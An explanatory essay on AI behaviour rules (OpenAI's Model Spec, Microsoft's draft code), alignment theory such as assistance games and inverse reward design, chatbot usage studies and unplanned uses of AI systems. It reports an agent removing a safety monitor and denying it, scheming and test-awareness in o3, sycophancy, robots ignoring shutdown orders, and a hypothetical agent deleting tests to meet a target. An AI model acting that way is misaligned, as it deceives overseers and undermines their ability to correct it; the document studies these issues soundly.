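The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's guidance for cases where an instruction differs from the user's aim. OpenAI wants its model to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and to check with users who might not endorse the request on reflection. For example, someone who asks for help with an angry email may regret sending it. The model can raise this, but it should not treat its prediction that the user will have second thoughts as "a decision the user has already made", and the user still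 decides whether to send the email.

OpenAI also limits how far a model should guess at what people want. A novelist can ask for a purely encouraging reading of a manuscript, but without such a request the model should give an objective opinion, even if the novelist is obviously hoping for praise.

Microsoft published its own draft, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, on 14 September 2026. Microsoft intends the 37-page code to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI", which Reece (2026) welcomed as a rejection of the idea that AI could become humanity's peer.

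THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail if it can't complete it within the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to halve the running time of a set of software tests by tonight. The quickest way is to delete the slow tests, which would satisfy the instruction but defeat its aim. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should infer that the manager wants the same checks done faster, and ask before removing any. If the tests can only be sped up by using a server the agent has no permission to use, then under Microsoft's draft it should leave the job undone and accept the failure. OpenAI's rules should lead to the same result,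 because they forbid a model to get round restrictions by delegation or indirect action. OpenAI's document gives more guidance on working out the aim, while Microsoft's ranking is clearer about what to give up when the aim can't be achieved.

Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the top level, which nobody can override, to the user level. Users can now explicitly override the rule, although he mentions an assessment by Claude Opus that this changes little in practice.

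### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before updating the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Neither fact shows how often models break the rules. Publishing a rule against flattery had already failed to prevent it in the GPT-4o update.

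*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. It generated prompts to test more than 100 statements from those rules and had the developers' own models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This method is lenient in one respect, because the judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

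Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for the cases that Mowshowitz finds missing. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, they generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to 12 models. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. When the researchers checked OpenAI's models against its Spec, requests that produced strong disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to show frequent violations. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately with each other. If careful readers can't agree on whether an answer obeys a rule, more training on that rule is unlikely to help, and the developer should rewrite it.

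Training on written rules can still change behaviour a great deal. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model on a short set of principles against acting covertly, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduces covert actions, so the improvement in ordinary use is probably smaller. All three studies used models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

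### Russell's proposal

Written rules tell a system more about what people want, but a developer still turns them into a score and trains the system to raise it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, objects to this whole arrangement, which he calls the standard model of AI: people define an objective and the machine does the rest. Outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, he thinks people have very little chance of defining the objective completely and correctly. He suggests three principles instead:

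- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Researchers formalise a system's uncertainty about its goal as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot work for the same payoff, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff the person might have in mind, called a prior, and updates it as it observes what the person does. The person can also choose actions that teach the robot, such as correcting a small mistake early to prevent a larger one.

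Uncertainty only makes a difference if more information can arrive. Suppose an assistant could book a non-refundable flight, and estimates a 70% chance that the trip is worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant could learn nothing more, it should book, exactly as if it knew for certain that the trip was worth 1. But if it proposes the flight and the user vetoes bad trips, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Writing *U* for the unknown value of an action, the general rule is:

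*average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)*

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that is uncertain about a rational person's preferences has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off. The robot expects waiting for permission to turn out at least as well as either acting at once or doing nothing.

Real users make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than booking at once as long as *e* is below about 46%. For an assistant that is 95% sure the trip is good, booking is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so an error rate of 10% is enough to make it book without asking. A system built this way defers to people only while it is uncertain enough about what they want and estimates that they are likely to be right.

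The approach also needs far more computation than pursuing a fixed reward, because the system has to plan for many possible goals at once. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for an assistant that helps a player build in the game Minecraft, where the player might want any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. Players needed fewer actions with its help. This is a large step beyond earlier examples, but a Minecraft house is a much simpler goal than a good holiday, let alone a good life.

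### Grass, dirt and lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward that somebody has already written. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers it to travel on dirt rather than grass. The designer writes a reward and tests it on maps of grass and dirt, where the robot behaves well. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which the designer never considered. The reward has no special penalty for lava, so a robot that optimises the reward as written will drive straight across it.

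The researchers instead have the robot assume only that the written reward led to good behaviour on the maps the designer had in mind. Writing *r* for the written reward and *w* for the true one, Bayes' rule gives:

*P(w | r) ∝ P(r | w) × P(w)*

*P(r | w) = exp(β × V(r, w)) ÷ sum of exp(β × V(r′, w)) over every reward r′ the designer could have written*

Here *V(r, w)* is how good the behaviour *r* produces on the test maps would be if *w* were the true reward, and β describes how carefully the designer chose.

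Suppose β is 1 and the test map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and the other over two of grass. The true reward is −1 for each dirt square and either −5 or −1 for each grass square, and the robot initially gives each grass value a probability of 50%. The designer can write a reward function that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and writes the one for dirt.

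| True cost of grass | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of writing the dirt reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | −10 | 99.8% | 89% |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 11.9% | 11% |

The robot has learned from the written reward that grass should probably carry a high penalty. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that a lava square should carry a penalty of 100 and a 90% probability that the penalty should be 1, as for dirt. Neither test route crossed lava, so *V* is the same in both cases, and so is the chance that the designer would write this reward. The missing lava penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and the probability that it is dangerous stays at 10%.

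In use, the robot can cross one square of lava or take a detour over six squares of dirt. Under the literal reward, the crossing has a penalty of 1 and the detour a penalty of 6, so the crossing looks better. But the robot allows for a 10% chance that the lava carries a penalty of 100, which raises the crossing's average penalty to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so it takes the detour.

With a starting probability of 3% instead of 10%, the average would be about 4 and the robot would cross. The Bayesian step keeps the robot uncertain about lava but does not determine how much risk it should take. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore added a cautious planner, which samples possible true rewards and picks the route whose worst result is least bad. In their small simulations, these robots entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

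### Bad assumptions and too much caution

The same caution would keep the robot off a wooden bridge that the designer forgot to mention. A system that avoids everything unfamiliar is of little use in a varied world, so its owner may switch the safeguard off.

The obvious remedy is for the robot to ask a person whether the lava is dangerous. It would then cross in nine cases out of ten and take the detour in the other, travelling an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 squares. Always taking the detour means travelling 6 squares, so an answer is worth up to 4.5 squares of extra travel. This works well for a few questions. If the robot asks forty times a day, its owner will probably approve requests without reading them, which raises the error rate *e* and weakens the case for asking.

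Wrong starting assumptions can be hard to fix. If a robot starts with a probability of zero that lava is dangerous, no evidence can change it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by another number and the result is still zero. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a robot with a mistaken model of its designers ignores an order to shut down. Russell writes in his summary that the guarantee of non-negative value to people depends on assumptions about the prior.

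A robot will also be too confident if it overestimates how careful its designer was. The table above assumes a fairly careful designer. If the designer was careless, with a β of 0.1, the probability that grass is undesirable falls from 89% to 59%.

A prior that gives every possibility some probability protects against lava that the robot can recognise, but not against a hazard that it cannot distinguish from dirt. Standard engineering precautions, such as a speed limit and an off switch that works whatever the robot has calculated, are still necessary.

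### Incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare a misspecified reward to a contract that doesn't cover every case. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters, such as how hard an employee worked.

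Their example is a job moving boxes across a room. One day a vase is in the way, which the contract doesn't mention. A human worker walks round the vase, knowing that breaking it would be wrong, would anger the employer and might lead a court to award damages. Custom and law cover what the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded for moving boxes, with no knowledge of those customs, would knock the vase over if that were quicker.

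Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should not expect to write a complete reward, and should build systems that can work out how a community would fill the gaps. This could mean training a system to predict which actions people would condemn and to treat those predictions as implied terms of every instruction. OpenAI's new guidance on following social and professional norms relies on a similar idea.

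The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest, and a fixed wage can work better. An AI developer who can measure whether a model's code passes its tests, but not whether it will be easy to maintain, has a similar reason to reward test results less strongly.

Unlike a robot in an assistance game, workers have interests of their own. They can shirk, and they can lose their jobs. Russell makes this point about economists' models of employment. Because the robot has no interests apart from the person's, threats of dismissal or damages would have no direct effect on it. But the comparison still holds for the gaps, which would exist even if the worker wanted only to help.

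Relying on outside norms also takes ongoing work, because somebody has to collect evidence of what they are and keep it current. In contract law, courts settle disputes and publish their reasons, so later parties know how a judge would fill the same gap. Most disputes over what a chatbot should have done never reach anybody with that authority. Norms can also be unjust, or differ between where a developer collected its data and where people use the system. Some situations are too new to have norms; for example, few people have a settled view on how many shops one person's agents may phone in an afternoon to ask for a discount.

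### More than one person to serve

An assistance game with one person does not cover what to do when people disagree. Russell treats this as an open problem and lists difficulties, including people who want others to suffer, people who mainly want to have more than their neighbours, and the lack of a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

OpenAI's chain of command is a practical answer to part of this. If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only its own products and a customer asks about a rival's, the shop's instruction normally takes priority. Developers benefit from being able to predict this, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this kind of ordering over having models pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement. But ranking who may give instructions does not determine how much weight to give people who give none, such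 as a user's brother when the user wants advice about a family quarrel. For these people, the model has to use its judgement to apply the Spec's more general rules on harm and care.

### Are preferences the right standard?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to Russell's first principle, arguing that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. People often form a preference on the spot by weighing reasons. Some values also can't be measured on a common scale, so a person may have no settled ranking of a career against a friendship for a machine to discover. A system that learns only which option someone picks doesn't learn the person's reasons, which it would need to judge an unfamiliar case.

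Preferences also change, and a system can change them. Russell warns that a machine rewarded for satisfying preferences might change them to make them easier to satisfy. He says social media algorithms already do something like this by making users' clicks more predictable, but Milli and colleagues didn't test whether the ranking changed people's tastes in their Twitter audit.

A defender of preferences can interpret the word broadly, to include people's moral views and their wishes about what they should come to want. Russell intends his systems to respond to human values "whatever they are". This answers the objection that preferences are shallow, but it makes the third principle harder to apply, because behaviour is weak evidence of what somebody would want after careful thought. For example, the party guest who ate the whole bowl of chips might, on reflection, have wanted the host to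 take it away, but the host could not have learned this from the guest's behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Like a good accountant, a tax assistant should refuse to invent a deduction even if its client would strongly prefer one. Established professions have already written down much of their standards. But a general chatbot may act as an accountant, a tutor and a confidant within the same hour, so its developer has to decide which role's standard applies before the model can follow it.

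## Finding uses nobody planned and testing whether they work

A developer has to learn that people use its chatbot as a tutor or a confidant before it can set standards for those uses, as OpenAI found with personal advice. Providers keep records of what people type, but these are private, and no team could read millions of messages a day.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, has language models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

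1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and an algorithm groups the answers that are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
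4. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

The main advantage is that nobody has to list the uses in advance. Among a million Claude conversations, the researchers found groups in which people wanted Claude to run a fantasy role-playing game or interpret their dreams. They also tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations probably change subject more often than artificial ones.

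A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so price is a minor obstacle. The minimum group size makes rare uses harder to see. If a use accounts for one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten examples, and a minimum of 50 would remove them all. The provider would need a sample of 500,000 to expect 50 examples.

The minimum protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since presented a method for extracting private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) proposes a version with differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one contribution can change the published result.

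OpenAI instead starts from a fixed list of uses. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a language model gives each message one of 23 labels, grouped under seven topics. The model's instructions are the same as in OpenAI's first usage study in 2025. Keeping the list fixed lets OpenAI compare one month with another, but a new kind of use will be counted under whichever existing label fits it best.

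The purpose of a message can also depend on who sent it. A question about photosynthesis may be homework for one person and curiosity for another. For this reason, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, used a model to write a short profile of each user from all their conversations, then to classify each conversation using that profile. This probably gives better labels, but it requires a model to read each user's whole history.

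### What people use chatbots for

OpenAI's latest figures, from October 2026, cover a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, rose slightly to 28.1% and is now the largest topic. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five seeks information. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%.

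Writing's share of messages fell, but the number of writing requests still rose if total messages grew by more than 59% over the period. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* also excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so some of the programmers missing from the data may have switched to products it doesn't cover.

Anthropic (2026) classifies conversations by what Claude produced. In its June report, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Anthropic records the purpose separately because people use the same type of output for different things. For example, they wanted 44% of the plans and strategies for work and 49% for their private lives. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

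Outside researchers rely on people who agree to share their histories. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows a panel in the United States. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks.

| Study | Sample | Main result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 million ChatGPT messages a month | Practical guidance 28.1%, writing 21.4% | Business accounts, Codex, and people who opted out of training |
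| Anthropic | Claude chats and sessions with its Cowork agent, spring 2026 | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15% | What people did with the output |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, 65,689 American adults | Health is the main subject of 10.2%, the most of any | People unwilling to share, and other chatbots |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, 1,252 people | Personal use 55–64% in each country | Most office workers, and other chatbots |

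Smaller samples have their own biases. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from 300 people who each had at least 100 conversations, which excludes occasional users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used 37,845 conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting what they typed be published, and few people would ask about private matters such as a rash or a debt under those conditions.

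How researchers count conversations can matter more than whose conversations they sample. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers data, but a classifier that checks every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, finds it in 22%. A request for a meal plan that mentions diabetes would probably count only toward the second figure, although an error about diabetes could do the most harm.

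Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the same conversations twice, once with OpenAI's fixed categories and once with a method like Clio's. The second method revealed uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and ways to earn money online accounted for almost 6% in both India and Pakistan. Religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's categories can count a question about religious practice and one about symptoms as the same use, practical guidance.

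They also found that people increasingly used ChatGPT to express feelings or reflections, in roughly a fifth of conversations by the end. This figure is too high. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier had labelled as expressive really were, and it had caught 78% of those that were. A rough correction is:

*true share ≈ labelled share × precision ÷ recall = 20% × 0.35 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 9%*

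Precision was 35% and recall was 78%. Many of the mislabelled conversations combined something personal with an ordinary request. In one, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Tests that treat emotional support and factual accuracy as separate subjects will miss conversations like this one.

### What surveys add

Logs show what share of messages or conversations involve a particular use, whereas surveys show what share of people have tried it. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that in OpenAI's 2025 study, 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflections. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, 10% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. These results are compatible. For example, if 100 people have 50 conversations each, and ten of them discuss their feelings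 in ten of those, then 10% of the people have discussed their feelings but only 2% of all the conversations were about feelings.

Researchers can also use surveys to ask people what happened after the chat ended. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to samples of their Claude sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had estimated for their occupations from its logs. Large majorities also reported working faster and learning more, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

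A lack of user reaction in the logs is poor evidence that an answer was right. The Rutgers researchers found that users reacted to ChatGPT's answers in 19% of conversations about politics and asked for evidence in 0.22%. A provider can learn from its logs that people have adopted a new use, but it will usually need another source to find out whether the use works.

### The share of use that no test covers

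A provider can compare its list of uses with its list of tests. It needs a rule for what counts as covered, and a practical one is that a test covers a conversation if bad answers to requests like it would lower the test's score. Here is the calculation for an imaginary chatbot:

| Use | Share of conversations | Part covered by a test | Share not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 30% | 90% | 3% |
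| Factual questions | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| Practical advice | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Translation | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Personal problems combined with a request | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Unclassified | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **62%** | **38%** |

The last column multiplies each share by the part that no test covers, so practical advice gives 25% × 60% = 15%. To fill in the third column, two people could each judge 100 conversations from every category, chosen at random from those whose authors have agreed to this use. With that sample size, an estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, which adds only 1.2 points of uncertainty to the total.

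If the judges ignored language, the tests are all in English, and 30% of the conversations in every row are in other languages, coverage would fall from 62% to about 43%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that expressive conversations were less often in a country's dominant language than requests to carry out a task, so English tests may cover least well the conversations in which people disclose the most.

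The provider should consider more than the size of each gap when deciding where to start. Advice on removing a stain can wait, but the provider should soon examine the 6% of conversations about personal problems, and also the unclassified 4%, where an unplanned use is likely to appear first.

### Why a system can serve a purpose it was never trained for

Language models have uses nobody planned partly because their training objective is broad. A model cannot store a separate rule for every sentence it has to predict, so training favours patterns that reduce the loss on many pages at once, such as a representation of cause and effect or of formal tone. The same patterns can help with tasks that nobody included in training. The spam filter from around 2000 had learned only how strongly each word suggested spam, so little of what it learned could be reused for other tasks.

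The interface also affects how easily people can find new uses. That filter accepted an email and returned a decision, so trying it on something else usually took a programmer. A chatbot accepts any text, so anyone can test an idea in a minute without asking the developer.

Users also know things that designers don't. In a 1976 paper, Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the history of scientific instruments such as the electron microscope. Of the innovations that users considered significant improvements in what the instruments could do, users had invented, built and first tested about 80%. He later explained such results by describing some information as "sticky", meaning hard to pass from one person to another. Manufacturers know how to build instruments, but a user who finds it harder to explain a need to them than to build a crude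 solution will often innovate first.

Von Hippel counted only innovations that had proved useful, so his figure does not show how many users' ideas failed. His users were scientists, who could check whether a modified microscope gave a true picture. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks associated with an occupation other than the user's own. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to review a lease knows what they need better than any designer does, but may be unable to tell whether the review is any good.

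In his 2007 paper *Designing for Appropriation*, the human–computer interaction researcher Alan Dix advised designers on appropriation, his term for people adapting a technology to purposes its designer did not foresee. He accepted that designers can't plan for the unexpected, but thought they could make room for it. They can leave some features open to interpretation, let people see what the system is doing, and make the intentions behind it clear so that users don't defeat them by accident. He also advised designers to watch how people use the product and improve it to support those uses.

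In 2021, users of two AI systems could see more than a final answer. AlphaFold's developers published a confidence score for every part of a protein, and OpenAI released the internal numbers of an image-matching model called CLIP. Both later served purposes that their training objectives did not mention, as did a video generator in 2025:

| System | What training rewarded | New purpose | Who found it | How they tested it |
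|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting a protein's shape, and how accurate each part of the prediction is | Finding parts of proteins that have no stable shape | Its developers at DeepMind, followed by outside biologists | Comparison with regions that experiments had shown to be disordered |
| CLIP | Matching images with their captions | Steering an image generator towards a description | Artists and programmers outside OpenAI | By eye at first, later with human raters |
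| Veo 3 | Producing realistic videos that fit a description | Solving visual puzzles | Researchers at Google DeepMind | Puzzles with known answers |

### AlphaFold's confidence score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most chains fold into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict those shapes from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. It also learned to give each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted shape around it would match an experiment. This score was meant to help biologists decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

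Some stretches of protein are disordered, which means they keep changing shape. We would expect AlphaFold to give them low confidence scores, because they have no single correct shape and are often missing from the laboratory structures. But a score can also be low because AlphaFold has too little information about a stable region, so researchers had to check which explanation was usually right.

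In 2021, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues at DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins. They compared the scores with regions that experiments had shown to be disordered, and found that a very low score was a strong sign of disorder. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto reported in 2022 that how exposed each part of the chain was to water in the same predictions was an even better sign.

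A high confidence score turned out to be less informative. Alderson and colleagues found in 2023 that AlphaFold confidently predicts shapes for nearly 15% of disordered regions in human proteins. Many of these regions take the predicted shape only under certain conditions, such as when attached to another molecule. A biologist who treated every high score as proof of a stable shape would get these regions wrong.

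The same score failed at a similar-sounding task, detecting when a change to one amino acid damages a protein. Such changes can make a protein less stable, and some cause disease. In 2023, Pak and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold's confidence falls when a change does damage. They compared the change in score with laboratory measurements of stability and with the brightness of thousands of altered versions of a fluorescent protein, and found a very weak correlation or none.

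The failure makes sense because the score estimates whether a predicted shape is accurate, and AlphaFold can be right about the shape of a protein that has become less stable. McBride and colleagues had more success in 2023 by measuring how far the predicted shape moved near the change, which on average agreed with the movement in experiments. A system may therefore contain useful information about a new problem even when its most convenient number does not.

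### Steering images with CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. In each round, training rewarded the model for giving the real pairs in a large batch of images and captions a higher matching score than all the wrong combinations. OpenAI mainly wanted a system that could recognise objects without special training for each kind. It also used CLIP to pick the best pictures from DALL·E, its image generator.

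Within weeks of CLIP's release in January 2021, the artist and programmer Ryan Murdock had connected it to a separate image generator, which had no training in following descriptions. Katherine Crowson soon built a popular version with a different generator. The method starts with a random picture and repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes a picture from a list of numbers.
2. CLIP scores how well the picture matches a phrase such as "a lighthouse in a storm".
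3. The program calculates which small changes to the numbers would raise the score.
4. It makes those changes and generates the picture again.

This turned a matching score into an objective, so Goodhart's law applied. The program could raise CLIP's score with textures that meant nothing to a person. Crowson and others reduced the problem by scoring many random crops of each picture, because a trick that raises the score of the whole picture often fails on the crops.

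At first people judged the results by looking at them. That is enough for an artist who wants an interesting picture, because the artist can see whether the result is good, but comparing methods takes more care. In December 2021, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP steering with a newer technique in which the generator itself learns to follow descriptions. Human raters preferred the newer technique both for realism and for matching the description. CLIP steering could raise CLIP's own score further, so judging by that score alone would have favoured the method that raters liked less. The researchers suspected that CLIP steering was exploiting CLIP's mistakes.

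### Video generators and mazes

A video generator learns to produce plausible videos. To do that well, it has to represent some facts about the world, for instance that a ball can't roll through a wall. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether Google's Veo 3 could use such knowledge to solve problems. They gave it a picture and an instruction, then checked the resulting video. In one test, it had to show an object moving through a maze to the exit without crossing a wall.

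Across all their tasks, they generated 18,384 videos. Given ten attempts at each maze on a five-by-five grid, Veo 3 succeeded at least once on 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. This is a large improvement for a skill that nobody had trained directly, but the number of attempts matters. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance *p* of success on one attempt would follow from:

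*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78, so p ≈ 0.14*

If instead Veo 3 always solved some mazes and never solved others, a single attempt would succeed 78% of the time. The ten-attempt result is compatible with any single-attempt rate between the two. It is a good measure for someone who can check each video automatically and keep a correct one, but someone who will use the first video without checking it needs the single-attempt rate.

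It can also be unclear which part of the product solved the puzzle. Commercial video services often have a language model rewrite the user's request before passing it to the generator. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore gave some of the same pictures to Google's language model alone, which could not reliably solve the mazes. Tong and colleagues, in *Thinking with Video* (2025), found that OpenAI's Sora 2 answered 92% of the problems in a well-known mathematics test. But when they switched off the rewriting step in another generator, its performance on written problems collapsed, so a language model was probably doing the mathematics in Sora 2 as well.

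In October 2025, Guo and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion about Veo 3 after testing it on 12 kinds of reasoning. They found it promising over short stretches, where it kept objects and positions consistent, but weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They concluded that it could not yet reason reliably by itself. These results apply to the generators of late 2025, and a newer one would need the same tests before anybody relied on it.

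### How much evidence a new use needs

People have to test each new use of a system separately. AlphaFold's accuracy at predicting protein shapes did not show that its confidence score would detect disorder, and the score's success with disorder did not show that it would detect damaging changes. Researchers could answer each question only by comparing the score with relevant experimental results.

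The test should use cases like those people will bring, and judge the results by a measure other than the score the new use relies on. It should also compare the system with whatever people would otherwise do. If a free guide from a tenants' association catches more bad clauses in a lease than a chatbot does, the chatbot's score of 85% is a weak reason to use it.

How much evidence is enough depends on what a failure costs and whether the user would notice it. Someone making a poster can throw away a bad picture. The shop owner with a lease may not discover a missed clause for years, so somebody has to check the reviews against those of a lawyer. A short trial without problems shows less than people tend to think. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about:

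*3 ÷ n*

If a system reviews thirty leases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in ten, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 reviews without a serious error.

Requiring this much evidence before anyone tries anything would have prevented all three successes. Murdock did not need a trial with human raters to make strange pictures, and DeepMind had to come up with the disorder idea before it could test it. Experiments can stay simple and informal as long as the person running them bears the consequences of failure and can see the result. The provider should ask for proper tests before it advertises a new use, or when it sees from its logs that many people have begun to rely on one.

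### Is "general purpose" a marketing term?

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that large language models are not general purpose in any meaningful way, although companies often describe them as such. That description could suggest that the models have already been shown to work for any use. A language model responds to every prompt, so people can apply it anywhere, but they need to know a lot about the context to tell whether the response is useful. Rehak accepts that such systems can help with entertainment, artistic inspiration and programming, but he considers this far short of general purpose and calls the phrase "a greatly misleading marketing term".

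He is right that an open text box doesn't show that the output is good. The usage studies don't show this either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they could see people asking health questions but not whether the answers were accurate or helpful.

But a system can be general without being good at everything. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Testers can check a model's competence one task at a time, and models have passed some demanding tests. In 2025, reasoning systems achieved gold-medal results on Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is hard to reconcile with Rehak's claim that in many cases the output is only well-sounding commonplaces or fabrications.

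The phrase "general-purpose" can therefore fairly describe a system's breadth, but it is misleading when a seller uses it in place of evidence about a particular task. It is also a poor guide to reuse. Nobody sold AlphaFold as a general-purpose system, yet researchers found a second use in biology for its confidence score, though the score failed when tried for a third.

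## Recognising when an unplanned use does harm

Biologists learned that AlphaFold's confidence score could not detect damaging protein changes by comparing it with laboratory measurements, so the failure cost them little. People often come to rely on a new use without any such comparison. Harm can then arise in three ways:

- Nobody has shown that the system is accurate on the new question.
- A tendency that did no harm in the old use does harm in the new one.
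- The cost falls on people who neither provide the system nor use it.

### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

COMPAS, a program from the American company Northpointe, helps prison and probation departments decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to plan. It uses an interview and the person's criminal file. Its report covers needs such as housing or help with drug use, and gives three scores from one to ten for risk before trial, risk of any new offence and risk of a violent one. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012.

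Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he refused probation. Loomis's two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

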